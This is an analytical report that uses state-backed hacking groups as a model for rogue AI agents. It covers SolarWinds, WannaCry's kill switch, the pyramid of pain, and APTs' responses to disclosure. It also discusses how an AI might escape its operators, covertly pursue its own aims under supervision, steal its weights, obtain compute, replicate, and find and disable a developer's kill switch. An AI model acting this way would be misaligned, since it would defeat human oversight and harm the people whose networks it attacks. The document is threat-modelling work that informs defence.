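# State-backed hacking groups as a model for rogue AI agents

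## What are state-backed hacking groups, and how do they differ from scripted malware?

A state-backed hacking group is a team that breaks into chosen computer networks and stays in them for months or years. A government employs, hires or protects the team. The security industry calls such a team an advanced persistent threat, or APT. Most of these teams spy, and some also steal money or wreck systems. Several have kept working for years after outsiders published their tools and members' names, which makes them a possible model for an AI system that runs on the internet outside anyone's control. The older model for such a system is the worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and does only what its author programmed it to do.

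State-backed hacking groups, often called advanced persistent threats (APTs), tend to use less advanced methods than the name suggests. Hagen's *The APT Paradox* examined 60 campaigns from January 2024 to July 2025. To count as an APT, an attacker needed state backing or state-level capability, sustained operations against specific targets, and advanced tradecraft such as custom-built malware (malicious software). Even so, in 24 of the 60 campaigns the attackers first got in by deceiving a person. Only five began with a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

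### The usual forms

Some state-backed hacking groups are military units, and others belong to intelligence services. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant linked a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army, a finding David Bianco described as solid work in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). The US government holds Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, responsible for a break-in at several federal agencies, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

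Contractors and front companies are a looser arrangement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that Park Jin Hyok worked for over a decade for Chosun Expo Joint Venture, which had offices in China and North Korea and did programming for paying clients around the world. Prosecutors say the company was also a front tied to Lab 110, part of North Korean military intelligence. A later indictment, summarised in the department's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted*, alleges that Park belonged to military intelligence units, so it can be hard to tell contractors from soldiers.

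Tolerated proxies have the weakest ties to the state. They are criminals or volunteers with a safe haven, meaning territory whose government will not arrest or extradite them. In return, they avoid attacking that government's friends or do it favours. Whether such proxies count as "state-backed" depends on the definition. Hagen includes a group only if independent reporting shows that a state service tasks, commands, funds or controls it, and excludes groups that merely share a government's views. A gang that the police simply ignore would not qualify, even though freedom from arrest is one of the most useful things a state can give.

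### One intrusion from start to finish

The SVR's best-known operation targeted SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The SVR used the company to gain access to its customers, many of them government agencies and large firms.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders spent at least nine months inside the company's systems before they tried anything, using stolen credentials to study the software development environment and internal email. The company never established exactly when or how they got in. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert their own code into Orion while SolarWinds' machines were assembling it, and the test succeeded. The versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 carried a backdoor (a hidden program that gives an intruder remote access), which investigators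 later named SUNBURST.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded those versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. After a dormant period of up to two weeks, each installed copy of SUNBURST tried to contact a command-and-control server, a machine that sends orders to hacked computers and receives data from them. The group's operators could then choose which victims to pursue, and they ignored nearly all of them.

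Inside the chosen networks, the intruders used as little malware as possible. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), they preferred to log in with legitimate credentials and routinely removed their backdoors once they had that access. In many cases they also kept separate infrastructure (the servers, domain names, relay machines and accounts an attacker works through) for each victim, so a defender who found one server would learn little about the other victims. They stole documents and correspondence. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, quotes the White House's estimate that they had complete access to files and email at nine or more agencies and about 100 companies.

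The security firm FireEye was among the victims. It noticed the intrusion into its systems in November 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), and published its findings on 13 December. That was almost two years after the intruders' earliest known presence at SolarWinds. Such a publication is a disclosure, a term that also covers leaks, indictments and official statements that reveal a group's tools, methods, servers or members.

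### What a group's name refers to

FireEye did not know at first who the intruders were, so it tracked them under the placeholder name UNC2452. In May 2022 its analysts merged that label into APT29, an older label for a Russian group. The merger reflected a change in the analysts' judgement and did not imply that the intruders had changed.

Analysts group intrusions that share similar malware, servers and working habits, then name the cluster. Attribution, which means finding out who is behind an intrusion, comes later, if at all. Different companies see different parts of a group's activity, so one group can end up with several names. APT28, for example, is also called Fancy Bear, Pawn Storm and Sofacy. One name can also cover several groups. American prosecutors use the industry names "Lazarus Group" and "APT38" for several units of North Korean military intelligence, without matching each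 name to one unit.

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt so far to count the groups. It draws on 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023, some 24,000 pages. It also lists 603 names from three catalogues of hacking groups, after removing 800 duplicates and 281 entries that held little beyond a name. The reports mention only 446 groups, of which 263 are known to have state sponsors, so 603 is a poor guide to the number of government teams at work. The ten busiest groups account for about a fifth of all the campaigns, led by Lazarus (76), APT28 (64) and APT29 (35).

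The survey has three weaknesses. A language model extracted much of the information, and it missed a fifth of the group names in the roughly 120 reports that the researchers checked by hand. No definitive list of groups exists for checking whether aliases were merged correctly. Public reports cover only intrusions that somebody caught and chose to write about.

Its figures on duration also need care because they measure single campaigns, from the first known activity to the last, and a group may run dozens. Among the 235 campaigns with usable dates, half lasted 137 days or less, and the longest lasted 1,766 days. It is harder to say how long groups last, because the answer depends on how they are labelled. A team that seems to vanish after a disclosure may have returned under a new name, and two teams that share a name can look like one long-lived team.

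### Scripted malware and WannaCry's kill switch

Scripted malware is malicious software whose behaviour its author fixed before release. Examples include worms and the programs that run botnets, which are networks of hacked computers controlled from a common source. A botnet's controller can send new orders, but the program on each machine can carry out only the kinds of order its author built in. Every copy therefore has the same weaknesses. One signature (a pattern that antivirus software looks for) can detect them all, one patch can block them all, and sometimes one kill switch can turn them all off.

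WannaCry had such a switch. The worm began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017, encrypting the files on each computer it reached and demanding a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and patients lost an estimated 19,000 appointments.

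That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, ran a copy on a test machine and saw it look up a web domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain to count the infected computers, as he had done with several thousand others that malware used. He found out only later that he had stopped the worm. As he explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), each copy tried to connect to that domain, then quit if the connection succeeded and encrypted the computer if it failed.

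Hutchins suspected that WannaCry's domain check was a botched attempt to hide from analysts. Some test environments answer every web request, even for domains that do not exist, so an answer from an unregistered domain would be a sign that somebody was studying the malware. Other malware makes the same check with several random domains. WannaCry's developers had written a single fixed domain into the code, so once that domain was live, every copy that could reach it shut down.

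He also warned that the worm's creators could remove the check and try again. Altered versions appeared within two days. *WannaCry New Variants Detected* (2017) describes two from 14 May: one looked up a different domain, which a researcher registered at once, and the other spread but could not encrypt anything because part of it was corrupt. A day later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported another version and another domain registration. Somebody had to edit the worm each time because it could not fix its own weakness, and the edits were so slight that registering the new domain worked again. Patching gave more thorough protection. Every infected organisation in the English health service had been running Windows either without the available patch or in a version too old for regular support.

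American prosecutors allege that the Lazarus team wrote the WannaCry worm, and that the same team had attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 and stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. So scripted malware is often a state-backed group's own tool, and the important difference is that the people in the group can replace it.

SUNBURST, the backdoor used in the SolarWinds intrusions, also had an off switch. In December 2020 FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took control of the domain that the backdoor contacted and set it to answer in a way that made many copies shut down. When police, courts or companies seize or disable an attacker's infrastructure like this, it is called a takedown. The takedown worked on the program, but FireEye told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that the intruders had moved quickly to set up other ways into the networks they cared about, and that the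 switch would not remove them from there. In *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA expected removing them to be "highly complex and challenging".

### The pyramid of pain

How much a disclosure hurts a group depends on what it reveals. Bianco's pyramid of pain ranks the things a defender can learn about an attacker by how hard they are for the attacker to replace.

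File hashes form the base. A hash is a short fingerprint that an algorithm computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so an attacker whose file is on a blocklist only has to make a trivial change to it. IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, come next. Replacing one means moving to another server or relay, which Bianco thought a capable group could usually do "without even breaking stride". Domain names take slightly more effort to replace, because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, and a new name may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

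Artefacts, in the middle of the pyramid, are the distinctive traces that a tool leaves on a network or computer, such as a misplaced space in the label a program uses to identify itself to websites. An attacker detected this way has to work out which trace exposed the program, then correct and rebuild it. Finding the fault takes time, even if the repair is small.

Tools are the level above artefacts. Once defenders can recognise a tool by many traces, repairing it is pointless, and the group must find or write another that does the same job and then learn to use it well. Retooling means replacing malware, servers or methods that defenders have come to recognise, and at this level it takes substantial working time.

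Attackers' methods are at the top of Bianco's pyramid. If defenders can detect the behaviour of stealing and reusing stored passwords, switching to a new password-stealing program will not help the attackers, who have to learn another method. Bianco thought that a group that lost many of its methods at once would have to reinvent itself from scratch or give up, and he guessed that giving up would look attractive.

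The ranking comes from a practitioner's reasoning rather than from measurement, but defenders have adopted it widely. A research centre at the non-profit MITRE used it as the basis for a method of building detections that are harder to evade, described in *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024). Bianco complained in 2013 that defenders stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Mandiant's report on APT1 had described the traces of more than 40 tools, but most of the discussion he saw was about the report's list of domain names.

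A human group can make all of these replacements, while WannaCry could not make even the easiest one for itself. The replacements get harder at each level because the upper ones take skilled people's time.

### Rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and that no developer or operator still directs or can switch off. It is called an agent because it can act as well as answer. Surrounding software lets the model run commands, passes the results back to it and lets it choose the next step. Like a worm, such a system is a program and can in principle be copied, but it can also read a report about its own activities, write a different tool and change its plan. If it can do that quickly and well, changes at the middle and upper levels of the pyramid are much easier for it than for people, who need weeks for the same work.

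A rogue AI agent needs its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. If the only copy is on machines the developer controls, the developer can stop the agent by shutting them down, so a lasting escape generally requires a copy elsewhere. The agent also needs compute, the processors that run the model, which are mostly specialised AI chips. WannaCry ran on ordinary office computers in hospitals, but most of the strongest models cannot run on such machines. The agent also needs a network connection, infrastructure to work through, and some way to pay for all this or to take it without the owner noticing.

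The pyramid has no level for weights or compute, because human attackers have nothing quite like them. If the police seize every server that a hacking group uses, its members keep their skills and can start again on new machines. An AI agent's skill is in its weights, so if the seized servers held the last copy, the agent can't start again.

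## Who has compared AI agents to hacking groups, and how does the argument run?

Since 2023 several researchers have argued that an AI agent outside human control would resemble a team of skilled attackers more than a worm. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scripted malware does not last, because it cannot respond when defenders find its weakness.
2. Human hacking groups last, because they can respond.
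3. A capable AI agent can respond too.
4. Human hacking groups are therefore a better guide than worms to what a rogue AI agent would do once somebody discovers it.

WannaCry fits the claim about scripted malware if "last" means survive, though it did a great deal of harm in its few hours. Botnets fit less well, because some large ones have stayed active for years despite police action. Their programs are scripted, but people keep running them and can respond in ways the programs can't.

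The claim about human groups most needs evidence. Many groups have survived exposure, but that does not prove they survived because they could retool. Their members also have salaries, offices and a government that protects them from arrest. If those things explain their survival, an AI agent that retools just as well might still fail without them. The histories of exposed groups, and of criminals who had no state behind them, can help separate the two explanations. Testing the claim about AI agents requires evidence from intrusions that AI systems have carried out, preferably against defenders who fought back, because rewriting a tool that failed on one computer is much easier than recovering after the police have seized the servers.

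In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) explicitly compare rogue AI agents to APTs. They argue that a rogue AI system that pursues goals, persists and adapts should leave traces across the internet much as an APT does. They profile such a system with the Diamond Model, which analysts use to describe an attacker by its identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. They also found that analysts' frameworks, which were built for human adversaries, don't always fit AI agents. The one that fits worst divides every attack into a fixed sequence of stages, which an AI agent may not follow. A widely used catalogue of attackers' methods has no entry for an agent that misleads its own supervisors. The evidence is thin. The researchers interviewed 14 experts, but only three informed the chapter on behaviour, and none of those three knew of a confirmed attack by a fully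 autonomous rogue AI. The work concerns how to detect such an agent, so it offers little on whether one would survive detection.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor, one that existing defence doctrine does not cover because planners have considered only human enemies.

### How long would an attack take?

A 2023 study written for a research fellowship and posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site associated with effective altruism, tried to quantify the comparison. It used APT attacks as a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate what a new kind of case would be like.

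The author first estimated the labour in a major operation. After the SolarWinds intrusions, technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part. The author suspected exaggeration, because the executives' companies were among the victims, and instead assumed 200 people working 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours in total. The author also guessed that assembling a network of about 1,000 servers would take at least 10,000 hours, and used that figure as a lower bound for a whole attack. Neither estimate is based on records of hours worked.

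The study then converts labour into calendar time:

T = W / (N × V × F)

W is the workload in hours of skilled human labour. N is the number of AI agents working at once, and V is how many times faster than a person each one works. F is the fraction of their actions that serves the attack. A supervised AI system has to spend most of its effort on its assigned job to avoid suspicion, so closer supervision means a smaller F. T is the number of hours the attack takes, with the agents working day and night.

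The study's table applies this to three imaginary systems, each with a workload of 10,000 hours. The last two columns here are recalculated from the formula.

| N | V | F | Time printed in the study | Time by the formula | Time if F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) | 100 hours |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) | 20 hours |
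| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 0.01 hours (36 seconds) |

The top row of the printed table is wrong. Since 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, the attack takes the full 10,000 hours. The printed figure of 100 hours would be correct if F were 1. The author considered an attack feasible if it took between 1 and 100 days, so the correction moves this system from comfortably feasible to far too slow.

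For a rogue AI agent, however, F = 1 is the right value, because nobody is supervising it. The study mostly assumes that the AI system has not escaped from its operator's network, but notes that an escape would remove the brake. In the middle row, that would cut the time from 12 weeks to 20 hours.

These times assume that the work divides neatly among N agents, and they are too short if it doesn't. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 hours consists of steps that each depend on the one before. With 100 agents at five times human speed and no supervision, that tenth takes 1,000 / 5 = 200 hours, however many agents are available. The rest takes 18 hours, so the total is 218 hours instead of 20. Some delays are also outside the attacker's control. The SolarWinds intruders waited about five months between their test and the first release that carried their backdoor, and extra agents would not have made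 the company publish it sooner.

The formula also assumes that each agent has roughly the skills of a person. The author knew that an ordinary person is not a trained hacker, but ignored the difference and called the result a worst case. In a later comment, the author acknowledged that an outstanding team might need only hundreds or thousands of hours, while a weak team might need hundreds of thousands. That range alone could change T by a factor of 100 or more. An AI system's skills may also be uneven, and if it can't do one necessary step at all, running more copies will not help.

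APT operations involve long preparation, so the author suggested watching for similar preparation by AI agents. The main signs to monitor were changes to the files where an agent stores what it has learned and any attempt to gather a large network of servers.

### Could anyone shut rogue agents down?

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that researchers were neglecting AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Segerie wanted a nonproliferation treaty to come first, and compared such a system to an unusually intelligent biological virus, which could become endemic once it earned enough to rent the chips it ran on.

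The post started a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One critic thought such agents would matter little because they would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to shut them down, and would have to keep pace with the leading AI companies on far less compute. Others replied that an agent good at hacking could steal the companies' advances or take over other people's computers. Another objection was that businesses would legally run their own money-making AI agents, and this competition would push down the price of AI services until an outlaw agent could no longer cover its costs.

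The sharpest disagreement was about compute. A sceptic conceded that it would be hard to stop rogue agents from making money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from buying compute. The sceptic added that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

A commenter on the other side compared rogue AIs to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have proved very hard to eliminate even when governments spent heavily to do so. A rogue AI could similarly operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. Many AI chips were also privately owned, and some sellers and landlords asked few questions. The commenter concluded that authorities could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's chips, and that survival alone would not let the agents take over or cause great damage. But shutting down every agent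 of roughly human ability might still be very difficult.

Participants then estimated how much hardware an agent would need. One considered a very large model, with weights of about 10 terabytes, spread across 20 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The servers would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processed. The participant estimated that the chips would run at 20 to 25 per cent of capacity over a connection of one gigabyte per second, which would probably be workable. Someone else said they had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

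That calculation weakens the comparison with hacker networks. A hacker can work from a laptop, while this agent needs 160 specialised chips and somebody to house and power them. Hackers' long record of survival is evidence that police find it hard to catch every member of a dispersed group, but it is little evidence of whether governments could control the sale and rental of AI chips. The rented servers are better evidence of that, and they suggest that the controls were weak at the time, though governments could tighten them.

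### Tools and threat actors

A much longer study, from March 2026, is about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". Such an agent could carry out an entire campaign against well-defended networks, for weeks or months, without human supervision. It could also keep itself going by obtaining money and compute, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. To qualify, an agent must at least match the work of a sophisticated criminal gang, meaning about ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million and several months to spend on one operation.

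No AI system met that standard when the study appeared. The study extended the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and estimated that they would meet the standard between late 2028 and mid-2030. It stressed that this estimate was rough. The starting point for software tasks was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and has since surpassed, so the dates may prove too late.

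The authors treat such an agent as a tool while a government, gang or company directs it, and as a threat actor if its operators permanently lose the ability to direct, change or stop it. That could happen because its goals differ from theirs, an enemy tampers with it, or several agents interact in ways nobody foresaw.

The comparison with state-backed groups fits an agent that a government uses as a tool better than it fits a rogue one. The government can set up the agent's servers and restore it after a takedown. If the government loses control, the agent keeps its skills but loses that help. It is then more like a criminal gang, and crime is the model for what might follow. The study suggests that rogue agents might become "roaches of the internet", seizing poorly protected computers and multiplying, while constant pressure from the authorities keeps their numbers stable, as it does with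 cybercriminals today.

Even that much survival is uncertain. Early agents might fail to earn their running costs and die out quickly. An agent's goals might also drift, since they are not fixed instructions like a worm's. Drift could make the agent more or less dangerous, but it is unlikely to stay free for long if it stops caring about doing so. The developers would also be trying to regain control. They know the system well and might be able to reprogram it or use a built-in kill switch, which the agent would have to find and disable. Human hacking groups don't face quite the same threat, because their governments cannot rewrite members' goals remotely.

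The paper also names developments that could upset the balance, including agents that keep learning after their release and governments willing to shelter them. It cites botnets that outlive police action and illegal online markets that reappear within months of closure as evidence that shutting agents down permanently would be hard. These examples only partly support the argument, because human operators keep the botnets going and a new market under new management is a replacement for the one that closed.

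### Military agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous attack software is more worrying than the many cybercriminals already at work. One of their two reasons is that governments would build it. States already threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water systems, so they would probably design military agents to attack those systems. Smaller powers might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership. Competition would encourage governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

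The other reason is that an agent can copy itself. Once it has placed copies around the world, defenders have to find them all and can never be sure they have. Dubber and Lazar also describe a model divided among many machines, with spare copies of each part so that the network could repair itself after losing some machines. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would hamper such a network, but regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

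An agent with enough hardware could copy itself in the time it takes to transfer and load the weights. No human group can grow this way, and an intelligence service needs years to train a new officer. In this respect a worm is a closer model than a hacking group, though the agent that Dubber and Lazar fear would also respond as people do.

They answer several objections, including that autonomous agents would be too fragile. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than the physical world, because traffic follows published rules and carries labels. WannaCry and NotPetya, another worm of 2017, together did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. This is good evidence that software need not be clever to do harm, but weaker evidence that it can survive. If Hutchins guessed correctly about WannaCry's domain check, the worm misinterpreted a clear reply from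 the network, because well-labelled traffic does not reveal what a defender intends.

Another objection is that large models could not move without anyone noticing. Dubber and Lazar respond with four breaches, including the theft of data from the insurer Anthem, in which hundreds of gigabytes left without timely detection. But the weights of the most advanced models often take up terabytes, and according to the March 2026 study, a simple cap on outgoing data could make stealing them take months instead of days. An AI company that expects such a theft is also harder to steal from than an insurer that did not expect one. The breaches are more relevant to the period after the theft, when copies move between networks that nobody is watching closely.

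Dubber and Lazar do not expect a treaty to prevent any of this, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and states cannot prove which ones they hold without making them useless. They recommend that governments keep such agents away from proxy groups, develop ways to detect and disable the agents, and give power and water companies manual controls to fall back on.

### Worms and insiders as rival models

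Some researchers have kept the worm as their model and made it adaptable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes 15 trials, each starting with one AI agent on one hacked machine in a test network. The agent had to find other machines, break into them and copy itself without human help. It could also write new scripts to suit each target, which WannaCry could not do. The researchers left out features that would make the worm harder to detect or remove, because they wanted to show that the threat existed without building a usable weapon. The worm's ability to adapt to different machines is separate from the ability to recover after defenders have found it.

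*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The researchers consider the worms an extension of ordinary malware. Every model that completed their test was publicly available. A rogue agent built on one of the most advanced models would also have to steal or recreate the model's weights and find much more hardware, and current systems may have no lasting motive to copy themselves. On this view, the worm is a suitable comparison for a small, freely available system that somebody releases. Some sceptics expect rogue agents to be limited to systems of that kind, which would run on poor hardware, fail to improve and find no new zero-days.

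A third model is the insider, which applies before any escape. An employee who turns against an employer already has legitimate access, as does an AI system that a company has put to work. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposes borrowing from personnel security, the practice of vetting and monitoring staff, though it notes that much of that practice has little evidence behind it. Bollinger and colleagues, writing about detection, would similarly focus first on AI systems that exceed their instructions inside an institution, because existing systems already have the abilities this requires.

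When F is below 1, the 2023 formula describes an insider, such as a system that does its assigned work for 99 actions and pursues its own aim with the hundredth. The insider model is less useful once somebody catches the system. An employer can cancel a disloyal employee's access and end the threat in an afternoon, provided the employee has not already set up another way in.

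## What do hacking groups do after they are exposed, charged or sanctioned?

Most groups keep hacking after they are exposed. Some stop for a few weeks or months and come back with new servers and tools, while others show no reaction. A few seem to have disappeared, but there are signs that their people or their code carried on under other names.

The fullest comparison is *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020). Nine postgraduates at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs wrote it for Standard Chartered, a bank that had noticed a series of leaks about Iranian hackers and wanted to know what effect such leaks had.

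### The Columbia study

The students count nine groups in their summary, but they list and discuss eight. Seven have ties to governments, and the eighth, Cobalt, is a criminal gang that robs banks. The students picked notorious groups that many reports had already covered. They wanted two from each country so they could tell a national pattern from one team's habits. The only North Korean group was Lazarus, which they added at the bank's request.

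This way of choosing groups favours survivors, because a group that gave up after its first exposure would have few reports about it and so was unlikely to enter the sample.

The students counted a disclosure only if it revealed artefacts, tools or methods, which are the middle and upper levels of the pyramid of pain. They left out bare lists of file hashes, IP addresses and domain names. They added a level to the pyramid for the identities of individual hackers. For each group they built a timeline of attacks and disclosures from public sources and looked for pauses. In March and April 2020 they interviewed specialists in companies, government and universities to check their conclusions and fill gaps.

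| Group | Ties | Main disclosures | Effect, according to the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese military | Mandiant's report, February 2013; US indictment, May 2014 | Paused for over a month and took 153 days to return to normal; no recognisable activity after the indictment |
| APT10 | Chinese Ministry of State Security | Cloud Hopper report, April 2017; US indictment, December 2018 | Lost eight to ten weeks in 2017; no recognisable activity after the indictment |
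| APT34 | Probably Iran's intelligence ministry | Leak of tools and names, March 2019 | Lost eight to ten weeks |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | US indictment, July 2018 | Paused for about three months |
| APT29 | Russian intelligence | Company reports, 2014 to 2019 | No clear effect |
| APT33 | Probably an Iranian proxy | Company reports, 2017 to 2019 | No clear effect |
| Lazarus | North Korean military intelligence | Company reports from 2011; US charges, 2018 | No clear effect |
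| Cobalt | None (criminal) | Company reports, 2016 to 2018; leader's arrest, March 2018 | No clear effect |

American prosecutors had charged members of four of these groups. Two of the four vanished, one paused and one carried on. Both groups that vanished were Chinese, and the students attribute their disappearance largely to Beijing's concern for its reputation. Reports by security companies did not permanently stop any of the eight.

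Some of the figures are less reliable than they look. The students put APT10's 2017 disruption at seven weeks in their chapter on the group, citing an interview with one consultant, but at eight to ten weeks in their comparison of the groups. In their timeline, the group returned to its main type of target only in November 2017, seven months after the report. APT28's three-month pause, from July to October 2018, is also doubtful because the students record that researchers found the group using a new program called Lojax in September. The group might have installed Lojax earlier, but the finding makes a complete halt less likely.

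### APT1 in 2013

APT1's reaction is the best documented. On 19 February 2013, Mandiant published a report that described the group's servers, malware and methods and identified three of its members. Within a day, somebody in the group had changed the registration details of five domains, four of which Mandiant had just listed. APT1 then abandoned much of its infrastructure and began retooling. It resumed intrusions at a lower level on 25 March and was back to its usual level by 22 July.

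Mandiant later gave slightly different figures for the silence. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) gives them as 160 days for APT1 and 150 days for APT12, another Chinese group, which reportedly broke into the *New York Times*. Mandiant compared the number of sessions between hacked computers and the groups' command-and-control servers in 2013 with the number in the three previous years. The comparison matters because the report came out shortly after the Chinese New Year holidays, so part of the silence was an ordinary break, which both groups extended.

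The report affected more than the two groups. In a presentation a year later, FireEye (2014) said that all the groups had reacted in a coordinated way, which suggests that somebody above them gave an order. But the attackers changed only the traces that Mandiant had made public, and left those it had kept to itself unchanged. All the groups later returned to normal levels of activity, with the same targets and methods.

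Mandiant had described APT1's methods, the top level of Bianco's pyramid, in detail, but the group kept using them. Publishing a method hinders attackers only if defenders then build a way to detect it and install that on their networks, and many never do. In March 2014 the security company ThreatConnect even found APT1 using domains that had been on Mandiant's list for a year.

Five months was still a long delay for APT1, which Mandiant thought had hundreds of operators. Students at Columbia SIPA attribute it mainly to the group's dependence on its own malware, which took time and skill to replace. The group did not seem to have a second set ready.

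### Replacements prepared in advance

After about 2014, reports had much less effect. The students think this is because groups had begun to develop new tools continuously instead of waiting until they needed them.

In August 2013 FireEye described how APT10 used PoisonIvy, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. The group stopped using it for a time and seems to have been quiet for several months while it retooled. From 2014 it worked on new tools while running campaigns. In late 2016 it was testing three new malware families, which it introduced gradually alongside older programs. Reports on the group in 2015 and 2016 hardly disrupted it, because by then it had several tools.

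Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed the same change. One of them, Kurt Baumgartner, told Pinto that exposed groups used to shut down their infrastructure immediately, and that some stayed away for years. His example of the newer behaviour was Darkhotel, a group known for spying on business travellers through hotel wireless networks. It stopped attacking hotels but continued its other operations, and used a flaw in Adobe Flash that became public when somebody hacked an Italian spyware company.

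APT29 used several methods at once to keep operating after its tools were exposed. In July 2014 Kaspersky published an analysis of its malware. Within 26 days the group had altered and recompiled the code so that security programs no longer recognised it, and its other campaigns continued meanwhile. Recompiling rebuilds the program file from its source code, which changes the file's hash and many of its other traces and takes far less work than writing a new tool. In July 2015 FireEye described another of the group's programs, and a month later APT29 was inside the email system of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff with a different set of tools. The group also used separate servers for different victims, as it later did in the SolarWinds intrusions.

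The students found that APT29 usually had its next malware ready before anyone had described the last. They could not tell whether its programmers were exceptionally fast or the group kept a stock of finished tools. The difference matters when using such groups to predict what an AI agent could do. A fast programmer can respond to any discovery, even an unexpected one, whereas a stock runs out if discoveries come faster than replacements.

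APT28 updated its malware more routinely, whether or not anyone had written about it, using a flexible framework that let its developers change parts of a program often. A report therefore prompted them to make changes they already planned.

APT34's developers apparently read reports about them. After FireEye described their malware in May 2016, new versions appeared that created files named "fireeye". The students counted at least 25 disclosures about the group from 2016 onwards, and it often updated its tools in the middle of an operation. Only the leak of March 2019 clearly stopped it. An anonymous source released tools, server details, a list of 13,000 stolen credentials and compromised systems, and information about people associated with the Iranian intelligence ministry. By June the group was attacking people again, using fake LinkedIn profiles and three new pieces of malware.

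Disclosure can also help other attackers. Cobalt's first attack came three months after the source code of another gang's malware became public, and Cobalt's methods closely resembled that gang's. BAE Systems, a British defence company, concluded that attackers were also learning from the shared body of knowledge created by thousands of public reports, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*. BAE conceded that it was difficult to link a particular disclosure to a case of copying.

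### Surviving without retooling

Lazarus does not fit well with the argument that human groups last because they can respond. In February 2016 a coalition led by the company Novetta published details of 45 families of the group's malware. Instead of replacing them, Lazarus's programmers kept cutting up and recombining the same code, and researchers kept recognising it. In later attacks the group used a descendant of a backdoor from 2015, and its general plan of operations barely changed after 2013.

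Lazarus continued its attacks despite exposure and criminal charges. It robbed Bangladesh's central bank in the month Novetta published its report, then attacked more banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. After American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018, the group attacked defence, energy and financial organisations in several countries.

Two conditions made this possible. Lazarus usually got in by deceiving an employee with a well-researched email, and publishing details of its malware did not make employees harder to deceive. Investigators also could not arrest the people they identified as responsible. The students judged that North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, had little left to lose. Being identified after a theft does little harm to a group in that position, provided nobody detects the theft while it is under way.

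APT33 did not need to rebuild much either, because it used ready-made tools as well as its own and could switch when one became known. Three companies described its destructive attacks on the oil and gas industry in December 2018, and it attacked a Saudi chemical company in February 2019. A consultant told the students that the group cared little about having its tools exposed but worked hard to hide its links to the Iranian government.

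Cobalt survived without state backing, at least for a while. Security companies mostly described its thefts after it had taken the money and moved on to another method. After Spanish police arrested its leader in March 2018, activity in the former Soviet Union fell at first, but other members kept sending deceptive emails, and attacks on Russian banks followed in August. The students date no later attacks, and five months is too short to show that a gang can survive without its leader.

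The cases support two explanations of why groups survive. APT29 and APT10 kept working because they could replace their tools, which a capable AI agent might also do. Lazarus replaced little but kept working because its members were out of reach. An AI agent would not gain that protection by being good at rewriting malware.

### Did APT1 and APT10 really disappear?

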